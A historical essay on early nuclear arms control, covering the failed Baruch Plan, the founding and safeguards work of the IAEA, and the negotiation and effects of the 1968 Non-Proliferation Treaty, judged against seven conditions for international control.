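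American troops were leaving Europe in large numbers, and Washington relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army. Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within months, before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. OSTI's *international control*, part of an official American history of the Manhattan Project, gives this as the reason the United States refused.

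The order of steps in Baruch's plan was just as hard for Moscow to accept. One of the first steps was a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of how far its scientists had got and of how much uranium it had. He argued that the United States, which had bombs, factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world, was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards and would then decide whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. *Pravda* asked why the United States would be free to go on making bombs through most of the process.

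This problem predated Baruch, although he made the plan harsher. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. It also assured Americans that their country would be in a favorable position if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition. A Soviet reader could take the same assurance as a reason to refuse. The consultants left the schedule to diplomats, reasoning that it might determine whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. This was probably their biggest mistake, because the security they promised depended on completing the transition.

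Smaller steps can sometimes solve a problem like this, since neither side then risks much at once. They would have helped less in 1946, because most of what the Soviet Union had to offer was information, which a state cannot take back. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would also have helped American war planners choose targets, which they found very difficult in the late 1940s. Some American generals favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its nuclear plants bombed. Truman's government never adopted such a policy, but the Soviet fear of an attack was reasonable.

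The United States would also have given away information. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year program by as much as a year. Each government could therefore believe that it was being asked to go first.

### From the first speeches to the Soviet bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet government was doing much the same, while trying to learn what it could about the American program.

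The Soviet position shifted in the autumn of 1946. Historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables from Stalin's files. On 12 October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan on 29 October as a way of preserving the American monopoly. Nine days later he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed.

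Holloway doesn't think this apparent concession shows that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had started a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945. He also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so he needed a reasonable-sounding alternative. The new clause placed the inspectors under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The talks continued, but neither side changed its position on the order of steps. In November 1948, the Soviet delegation's draft instructions still described proposed quotas on nuclear production as useless without a ban on the weapons. The commission was dissolved in 1952, according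 to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), and President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of the following year was much less ambitious.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. But in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior wartime science officials, had predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

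### Why the plan failed

Many historians believe that Stalin would have turned down any plan. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, did not seem to fear an arms race, and expected either to catch up or to compensate with a larger army. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. The evidence for this view is strong, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the bomb either, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected of the Americans. It is also unclear whether an earlier approach would have gone better. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before the weapon existed, but Roosevelt did not take the advice.

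Wallace and other critics blamed the plan's terms. They were right that the plan was lopsided, and Washington could have improved it. Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs, so Baruch could have offered to stop at the outset. He could also have dropped his demand about the veto. The demand was worth very little because, as Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war whatever the Security Council did. By then, however, Baruch had told the American public that the demand was essential.

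Fairer terms might still not have satisfied Moscow. The United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations, and Skobel'tsyn expected that any international authority would in practice be American.

Secrecy and domestic politics did a lot of damage on the American side. From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Few people knew about that effort, so few could question his estimate. Secrecy rules also stifled dissent from Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought that the Soviet Union could find enough uranium. Truman got his belief in a long monopoly from Groves. Officials were also badly informed about their own arsenal. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the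 end of that year.

In February 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic spies, and support for international control fell sharply. Scientists, its most committed advocates, spent much of the year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the US nuclear program.

These failures led Washington to undervalue an agreement. A government that expected to lose its monopoly within four years would have had more reason to trade it away. Zaidi and Dafoe nonetheless conclude that better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement, because Stalin's opposition and the problem of sequencing would have remained. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one in which the two powers were equally strong in both conventional and nuclear forces, or had fewer conflicts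 in Europe and Asia. This seems right, but it means that the failure can't be used to determine which cause mattered most.

### Which of the seven conditions held

We can learn more from the plan's failure about the conditions that were present than about those that were missing. The first condition, a danger shown in public, held about as fully as it could, since Baruch spoke less than a year after Hiroshima. The fourth, an input that inspectors can count, also largely held, because every route to a bomb began with uranium.

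The second and fifth conditions were missing. American officials expected to stay ahead for many years and Stalin expected to catch up, so neither side saw the arms race as futile. Inspection would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.

The other three conditions were weak at best. The leading states had little shared interest in keeping newcomers out, because the newcomer that most worried the United States was the Soviet Union, one of those leading states. The reward for giving up the bomb was access to civilian nuclear technology that barely existed yet. The United States, as the dominant state, was willing to sponsor an institution but would accept limits on itself only in the plan's final stage.

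Public alarm was therefore not enough to secure an agreement, even at its height and with a material that inspectors could count. Opinion polls suggest this was partly because Americans were unwilling to hand over the bomb even though they feared it. In September 1945, about 90% thought that other countries would soon have the bomb, yet about 70% did not want to share its secret. The next month, 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported international control through the Security Council.

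## The founding and growth of the International Atomic Energy Agency

Seven years after the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency that would require far less of governments. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he suggested that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a common bank, which other countries could draw on for peaceful purposes. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that work could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection.

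The Soviet Union and Britain now had the bomb, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, adds that American officials had stopped believing in disarmament talks because it seemed too late to verify that neither side had hidden a stock of weapons. Secrecy was also failing, and American companies feared losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians. Röhrlich sees further motives, such as drawing public attention away from the military uses of atomic energy.

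Eisenhower hoped the bank would slowly shrink both arsenals, but it never came into being. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. The only part of the plan that survived was an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology and check how countries used it.

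### From Soviet refusal to the Statute

Moscow at first insisted that a ban on nuclear weapons come before anything else, as Gromyko had in 1946. Foreign Minister Molotov also objected that the plan would spread material suitable for bombs around the world. An adviser had to explain to the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Molotov was right. The adviser recalled that when Soviet officials asked how the United States would prevent this, the best answer available was that "ways could be found".

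After almost a year of fruitless direct talks with the Soviet Union, the United States drafted a Statute without it, according to the National Security Archive's *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*. The United States worked with seven friendly countries, most of them uranium producers. On 18 July 1955 the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations.

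Fischer, who took part in the negotiations, thinks that such an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. But Stalin's death in 1953 doesn't explain why the change took another two years. The Soviet government probably changed its position partly because the Americans had said they would go ahead regardless, and if it stayed out it would have no say in the rules. It would also have looked uninterested in helping poorer countries at a time when both superpowers were using research reactors to win friends. The United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had them with 26 by 1968.

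Demand for nuclear technology was high. In August 1955 about 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission had already predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the drafting group in February 1956. India's delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that safeguards would apply to countries that needed help but not to those that had their own uranium. Eighty-one countries approved the Statute that October, and it came into force in July 1957. Bechhoefer (1959) writes in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the most significant feature of the talks was their success.

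The negotiations succeeded largely because the terms were mild. A country that joined the agency had to pay its share of the costs, but it didn't have to accept inspectors unless it received help through the agency or asked for inspection. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the agency could respond to a violation by stopping assistance, asking for its materials back and suspending the member. It also had to report violations to the Security Council, which meant the United States accepted the veto over punishment that Baruch had rejected.

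Röhrlich's history of the agency, *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), centers on its promotion of nuclear technology. According to Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues in *Roundtable Review 15-24* (2024), Röhrlich regards technical help as the agency's main attraction for most members and the reason they stayed in a system that also inspected them. Many poorer countries saw safeguards as great-power imperialism, and industrial countries worried about espionage.

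### How safeguards work

Safeguards are a kind of audit in which a government declares its nuclear material to the agency and inspectors check whether the material is where it should be. They keep separate accounts for each "material balance area", which is a plant or part of a plant where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. The central document is an itemized list of the type, quantity, form and location of all the material in an area at a given time (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

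Inspectors choose items from the list, then count, weigh and sample them. They seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record movements between visits, so they do not have to measure everything again each time.

The agency then calculates the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

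How accurate the result has to be depends on how much material a bomb requires. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235.

Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 380 kg and ends with 67 kg. The material unaccounted for is 50 + 400 − 380 − 67, or 3 kg. Every measurement has some error, so this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone took 3 kg. If the standard error of the whole calculation is 2 kg, and inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of years when nothing is taken, they should investigate any figure above about 3.3 kg. The 3 kg would therefore not trigger an investigation.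 If someone had removed 8 kg, the inspectors would have about a 99% chance of seeing a figure above the threshold.

If the factory were ten times larger and its measurements had the same percentage error, the standard error would be 20 kg and the threshold would rise to about 33 kg. The chance of noticing that 8 kg was missing would fall to about 11%.

Small gaps in accounting are a problem at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. In 1967 the agency carried out its first inspection of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, at West Valley in New York State. Ten inspectors accounted for all but 0.3% of the nuclear material, which was a good result. But in a plant that handled 4,000 kg of plutonium a year, 0.3% would be 12 kg. Inspectors can take stock more often or stay at the plant permanently. They can also use seals and cameras, which don't depend on weighing, but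 none of these methods reveals material that a government never declared.

### How the agency gained its powers

At first the agency could inspect very little. It didn't hire an inspector until two years after its founding, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *Inspectors for Peace*. In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet support, that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division. The agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6.

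The United States also weakened the agency that year by letting Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European countries, inspect its own members. Washington cared more about European unity than about the agency. As a result, the agency's inspectors stayed out of most of Western Europe until 1978. The Soviet Union lost its main reason to support the agency's safeguards, since they would not apply to West Germany, the country it distrusted most.

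The agency's first general inspection rules, approved in January 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output of up to 100 megawatts, mostly research reactors. Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice, and the host government could veto individual inspectors, choose their route into the country and send officials to accompany them. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

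In June 1963 the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, astonished the Board by voting to extend the safeguards rules to larger reactors. He said his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer considers West Germany's growing nuclear industry the underlying cause, because the Soviet Union now wanted strong safeguards in case they could one day be applied there. He also mentions improved relations after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China toward a bomb.

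With both superpowers in favor, the Board approved a new safeguards system in 1965 for reactors of any size. It added reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. The United States began to require agency inspectors, instead of its own, in new and renewed cooperation agreements outside Euratom. Every customer except Japan objected at first, because they already knew the American inspectors, whereas the agency might send someone from a hostile country. They gave way because they needed American fuel and equipment. The agency's safeguards agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 countries in June 1964 and 78 reactors in 32 countries six years later.

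These rules still applied only to particular plants and shipments. The NPT required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and the Board approved rules for these "comprehensive" safeguards in 1971. The new rules covered far more material but gave inspectors less freedom inside each plant. The IAEA's Statute promises inspectors access "at all times to all places" relevant to their work, but the 1971 rules limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in plants that the government had declared, largely because the Euratom countries insisted on it. The United States and the Soviet Union secured the agency's right to make its own measurements, so that it would not be limited to checking each government's accounts.

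Iraq showed the weakness of inspecting only what a government had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found it all accounted for. In buildings at the same site that they did not visit, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors had little way of finding what Iraq had not declared. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but needed grounds for suspicion. *Asterisk* describes similar failures in Romania and North Korea, both of which had secretly extracted plutonium.

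In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can sign. Countries that sign must also tell the agency about their uranium mines, their research on the nuclear fuel cycle and their manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency also compares countries' declarations with outside information. Krawec, who considers which of the agency's tools might suit AI, describes a database that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check.

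The protocol is voluntary. It was in force in 140 countries in 2023, but Iran had stopped applying it in 2021. In a reply to Rentetzi and colleagues, Röhrlich argues that the agency knew about the weaknesses of its safeguards well before the 1990s and that member states lacked the will to fix them. This fits a pattern Fischer noticed over the agency's first forty years. Countries with advanced nuclear industries tended to limit the agency's involvement when things were going well and to give it more to do after a violation or an accident.

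### What the agency built and what it helped to spread

The agency seems to have created some of the conditions for its own later success. The Board took about 20 months, from 1959 to 1961, to agree on rules for small reactors. In 1970 and 1971, a committee in which 48 countries took part wrote rules for entire national industries in under nine months. By then the agency had years of experience with inspections. Its experts had worked out how to divide a country's nuclear industry into material balance areas, and it had run its first training course for inspectors. It had also rehearsed negotiating a comprehensive agreement with Finland.

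By 1967 governments had also seen inspectors at work in a plant, so they could estimate from experience how many one would need. In 1956 an American task force had thought that a moderately sized reprocessing plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. The test at West Valley used ten, though the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the plants and tasks differed.

One useful precondition arose by accident. At the 1956 conference on the Statute, Thailand proposed that a country should be able to request safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would ask for them. The conference accepted the clause anyway, and it later became a legal basis for safeguards under the NPT.

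The agency's political support came from Soviet worries about West Germany and from other countries' dependence on American supplies, not from the agency's own efforts. Its work made safeguards practical by the time the superpowers wanted them. Röhrlich also points out that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

The main criticism of Atoms for Peace is that it helped countries move toward building nuclear weapons. The British critic Leonard Beaton wrote in 1966 that "only a social psychologist could hope to explain" why nuclear powers would spread the industry needed to make such weapons. At the 1955 Geneva conference, France published the closely guarded method for separating plutonium from used fuel. India's 1974 nuclear test relied on a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Robichaud says in *Asterisk*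 that nuclear trade, especially under Atoms for Peace, accelerated the spread of the ability to make bomb fuel.

Fischer replies that the technology would have spread anyway, and that the real choice was whether it spread with or without controls. Fischer worked for the agency for more than twenty years and is hardly neutral, but there is evidence for this view. Norway and the Netherlands had a reactor running in 1951, though neither had taken part in the wartime bomb project. France gave Israel a reactor and reprocessing technology after the Suez crisis of 1956, outside any international program. Still, promotion may have made the technology spread faster.

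The charge applies more to the governments that exported the technology than to the agency. Most exports went directly from one country to another, and the agency supplied few large plants or large quantities of material, though it did make the trade respectable.

It is less clear whether the agency needed to promote nuclear technology as much as it did. The historian Akira Kurosaki, one of the reviewers in Rentetzi and colleagues, notes that Röhrlich's book doesn't establish whether the agency would have lost its importance if it had restricted access to technology. Röhrlich considers the question mostly academic, because sharing technology was written into the Statute from the start. The American agreements of the 1960s suggest that countries did accept inspectors in exchange for technology, at least where the supplier insisted. India's suppliers settled for a promise of peaceful use, and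 India used their technology to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

### The seven conditions in 1957 and 1971

| Condition | At the founding in 1957 | Under the rules of 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| **A danger shown in public** | Present | Present |
| **Rivals who do not expect to win** | Doubtful; the United States was far ahead in warheads | Largely present |
| **A shared interest in keeping others out** | Weak; both superpowers were courting customers | Strong |
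| **An input that inspectors can count** | Present, but methods untested | Present, with tested methods |
| **Inspection that does not expose the inspected** | Avoided by exempting the superpowers | Eased by limits on routine access |
| **A reward for those who give up the option** | Strong, though countries did not yet have to give up the bomb | Strong |
| **A dominant state that pays and binds itself** | Paid, but barely bound itself | Much the same |

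The agency could begin without the second and third conditions because it didn't limit either superpower's weapons or require anyone else to forgo them. The United States invited inspectors to four of its own reactors in 1962, but this was to let the agency test its methods. In 1957, states joined mainly for the reward, including some that disliked safeguards, and the agency had almost no power over its members. The shared interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons became strong only around 1963, and the agency's rules for large reactors, reprocessing plants and whole national industries all came after that.

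## The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

While the IAEA was hiring its first inspectors, the United States was still considering giving nuclear weapons to its allies. In 1957 Treasury officials suggested threatening to cut military aid to France to stop its bomb program, and President Eisenhower called the idea a grave mistake. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) shows from declassified papers that in 1959 Eisenhower's government revised its basic security policy so that the president could supply chosen allies with nuclear information, materials or weapons.

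Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, brought a resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons to the United Nations every year from 1958 to 1961. The US State Department at first called it "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. In the draft Ireland prepared before the 1961 session, nuclear powers would promise not to give the weapons away, and other states would promise not to accept or make them and to allow inspection, according to an Irish diplomat's report (Ronan, 1961, in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*).

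These terms later became the core of the treaty. The General Assembly adopted a modified version of the resolution in December 1961 with American and Soviet support, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted the United States to abstain. The resolution was not binding, and almost seven years passed before governments signed a treaty.

### From sharing weapons to withholding them

The main obstacle to the treaty was the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. President Eisenhower suggested it in his last days in office and expected it to become a European force that could fire without American consent. President Kennedy insisted on an American veto and hoped the fleet would satisfy West Germany's wish for a say in nuclear matters. Moscow saw it as a route to a German bomb. In August 1962 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly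 Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Germany was "the number one problem".

Two months later the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In the summer of 1963 the two countries set up a hotline for emergencies and joined Britain in a partial test ban that allowed nuclear tests only underground. Kennedy intended the ban partly to make it harder for more countries to develop the bomb.

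Nuclear sharing continued after the crisis. In December 1962 Kennedy offered Britain missiles for its submarines, and he soon made France the same offer on condition that it commit the missiles to a future Multilateral Force. The following July, as his envoy prepared for talks in Moscow, Kennedy said he wanted to avoid any clause that would stop the United States from giving weapons to France. American intelligence agencies were also not very worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. In a June 1963 estimate, they predicted that a Chinese bomb test alone probably wouldn't lead India to start a weapons program.

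American policy changed gradually in 1964. In April President Johnson ordered the government to stop helping the French program, but in June Rusk was still asking whether it had seriously considered giving India nuclear weapons if China acquired them. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. Miller argues that this test caused more alarm than earlier ones because China was poor, which suggested that many other countries could also build a bomb, and because its Asian neighbors did not yet have one.

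Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to review the policy. One option was to let some friendly countries build bombs. Gilpatric objected that an Indian bomb could lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian and an Israeli one, while a Japanese bomb could tempt Germany and Italy. In January 1965 the committee unanimously recommended a stronger effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, including heavy pressure on allies. It also said work on a treaty should not wait for a decision about the NATO fleet.

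Johnson had already lost enthusiasm for the fleet, which he later said he had supported because he thought Kennedy and Congress did. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) describes how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara found an alternative to offer the allies, the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee in which NATO defense ministers would discuss how the alliance might use American weapons. Moscow denounced the committee at first, but by June 1966 Dobrynin was indicating that his government could accept both the committee and the American weapons already in Germany if NATO gave up the fleet.

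In October 1966 Andrei Gromyko, by now the Soviet foreign minister, told Rusk that a treaty must forbid the transfer of warheads to states without nuclear weapons and to any alliance that included them. He also made clear that Moscow would pursue the treaty despite the war in Vietnam. By the end of November the two governments had agreed on wording that became Article I almost unchanged.

McDonnell attributes the success of the American and Soviet negotiations partly to the fact that neither side gained an advantage over the other. Each side could also see whether the other was keeping its word. American weapons in Europe stayed in American custody, as before, and nobody could have hidden the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, which would have had crews from several countries. The United States lost little by giving up the fleet, because it would have added little to NATO's military strength.

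### What each side received

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The articles at the center of the bargain follow, as published by UNODA.

| Article | Obligation or right | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help other states make them | Each superpower, since its rival could not arm its allies |
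| **II** | Other members may not receive or make nuclear weapons | The nuclear powers, and neighbors that feared each other |
| **III** | Members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards; all members require safeguards on their nuclear exports to such states | Exporters, which could compete under a common rule |
| **IV** | All members may use peaceful nuclear technology and must help exchange it | States that wanted reactors |
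| **VI** | All members must negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament | States without nuclear weapons |
| **X** | A member may leave on three months' notice if it explains what "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests | Any state unsure of its future security |

Another article promised cheap access to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbors.

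The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate on disarmament had no deadline. The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 had no article on disarmament, and its sponsors added one after Mexico and other states pressed for it. Any of the five recognized nuclear powers can block an amendment to the treaty.

Members without nuclear weapons had some leverage because the treaty was to run for 25 years, after which they could vote on its future. In May 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, giving up most of that leverage. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) identifies disarmament as one of the issues still dividing members after the failed 2026 review conference.

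Many states also benefited in a way that the nuclear powers didn't have to supply, because a country would lose less by going without the bomb if its neighbors gave it up too.

### West Germany and Japan

West Germany had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954, but its leaders still disliked the treaty. In December 1966 its ambassador in Washington complained that the draft would close off every option for taking part in nuclear defense. An American briefing paper, the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traced the German objections to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons forever while the Soviet Union still refused to let Germany reunify. One American diplomat reported that none of the 50 or 60 top German politicians and officials supported the treaty, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of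 Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*.

Washington wrote some German suggestions into the draft. West Germany also had a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and depended on American protection. Gilpatric had reckoned that this dependence would let Washington deter a German weapons program. American protection therefore served as both a reward and a threat. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, after a change of government, and ratified it in 1975.

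The Americans took longer to settle their policy on Japan. In November 1964, a month after the Chinese test, Rusk said he could imagine situations in which a Japanese bomb would be desirable. Two months later the Gilpatric committee named Japan among the countries that Washington should press to join a treaty, and Johnson assured Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear attack. Japan signed in February 1970 but did not ratify until 1976.

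### Explanations for the treaty

Coe and Vaynman explain the treaty as collusion between the superpowers. At first, each superpower expected to gain by letting some of its allies have the bomb. France and China then showed that allies with nuclear weapons become less obedient. Neither superpower wanted to restrain its allies alone, because the other could exploit the resulting quarrels, so they acted together. The drafting of Article I fits this explanation, because the superpowers settled the text between themselves before their allies had agreed to it.

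The theory is less convincing about why they began. France tested a bomb in 1960 and was already a difficult ally, yet Kennedy offered it missiles more than two years later. Leopoldo Nuti argues in the forum edited by Maddux that the Soviets' main worry was always West Germany, not China. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a bomb in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it.

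Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, sees the treaty as part of a long American effort to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends and enemies, using treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and sometimes force. His account explains well why Washington put so much pressure on its own allies. It fits poorly with the years before 1964, when two successive presidents were prepared to help allies with nuclear weapons. Gavin himself describes a dramatic shift in the mid-1960s. Miller's explanation, that the Chinese test made officials fear a chain reaction of proliferation, better explains the timing of that shift.

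Ireland proposed the treaty's basic formula in 1961, and smaller states later secured the article on disarmament. Latin American countries also agreed on their own nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967. But the Irish proposal did not lead to a treaty until the superpowers had settled their dispute over Germany, so smaller states seem to have influenced the terms more than the timing. Alongside the treaty's public bargain, separate bargains within alliances restrained regional powers, according to *Asterisk*'s summary of Jonathan Hunt's research (*The Nuclear Club*, 2022).

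Fear after the Cuban missile crisis can explain the hotline and much of the test ban, but not the treaty on its own, because American plans for sharing nuclear weapons survived the crisis by about two years. Nuti offers a better version of the argument. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally able to launch nuclear weapons on its own could draw the United States into a catastrophe, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba made that danger vivid. This probably made the planned NATO fleet easier to abandon, but the change was gradual and doesn't explain why the plan was abandoned in 1964 to 1966.

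Between 1962 and 1966, Washington became willing to give up more to get a treaty, while the Soviet aim of keeping the bomb from West Germany hardly changed. China's nuclear test made a treaty more valuable to Johnson just as he was discovering how few people wanted the proposed NATO nuclear fleet.

### The treaty or the alliances?

Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states drew on a secret study by McNamara, which listed eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa did build it, but Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

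China tested before the treaty existed, and the other three built their bombs outside it. A government that wants the bomb has good reason not to join, so this is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Three of the four countries that did not build a bomb were American allies, so the alliance, the treaty or both could explain their restraint. The fourth, Sweden, is more informative because it was neutral and, after years of work on a bomb, gave up the option without a formal American guarantee.

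Alliances alone were not enough either, since Britain and France both built bombs while they were members of NATO. Argentina and Brazil had active programs, stayed out of the treaty until the 1990s and had no American nuclear umbrella, but neither built a bomb. Hal Brands, another contributor to Maddux's forum, adds that in West Germany the presence of American troops may have mattered as much as the promise to defend the country.

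The number of nuclear-armed states has grown slowly since the treaty came into force in 1970. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired the bomb. The nine nuclear-armed states today are the five that the treaty recognizes plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Robichaud argues in *Asterisk* that security guarantees reduced the benefits of having a bomb, that safeguards and the threat of sanctions added to the drawbacks, and that these two approaches made each other more effective.

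Alliances probably did more than the treaty to restrain the rich industrial countries, which could have built bombs fastest. For most other members, which had no nuclear-armed protector, the treaty offered a way to forgo the bomb together with their neighbors. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) describe growing strain on the American promise to protect allies and examine what would happen if Japan sought its own bomb. That strain may soon provide a better test of the treaty's independent effect. If allies lose confidence in American protection but still keep to the treaty, the case for that effect will be much stronger.

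### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. It did not let inspectors check its declared material until 1992, and they soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In early 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea responded by giving notice of withdrawal, but suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended.

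In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. The other members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

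The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Article X requires a departing state to notify the council, which gives other governments time to react, but it does not say how they should respond. A state can therefore acquire technology as a member, come close to building a weapon, and then leave.

No other state has followed North Korea out of the treaty. Its departure damaged enforcement more than membership, because the great powers gradually stopped acting together. According to CSIS's *Friends with Benefits*, China has failed to stop banned goods reaching North Korea by sea and has contributed missile parts and launchers since 2017, while Russian support for North Korea makes it easier for China to do nothing.

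### The seven conditions between 1961 and 1968

The UN had approved the core of the treaty in 1961, so comparing that year with 1968 helps show which conditions mattered. Several conditions already held in 1961, so they cannot explain the delay. Governments knew what nuclear weapons could do, although the Cuban missile crisis and China's first nuclear test later made the danger more immediate. Inspectors could count uranium and plutonium. States that gave up the bomb could expect help with reactors and, in many cases, an ally's protection.

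The third condition, a shared interest in keeping others out, changed most. In 1961 the Soviet Union wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany, while the United States wanted to keep the option of sharing it. By the end of 1966 both preferred a general ban. However, keeping others out may not always require two superpowers. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that the superpowers' rivalry had made it easier for holdouts to evade pressure, and that American efforts against proliferation became much stronger once the Cold War ended.

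The second condition, that rivals do not expect to win, is harder to judge. The superpowers were becoming mutually vulnerable, which fits Boudreaux and colleagues' view that vulnerability had to come first. But the United States still had about four times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1966, and the treaty did not limit either arsenal, so both could sign it and continue the arms race.

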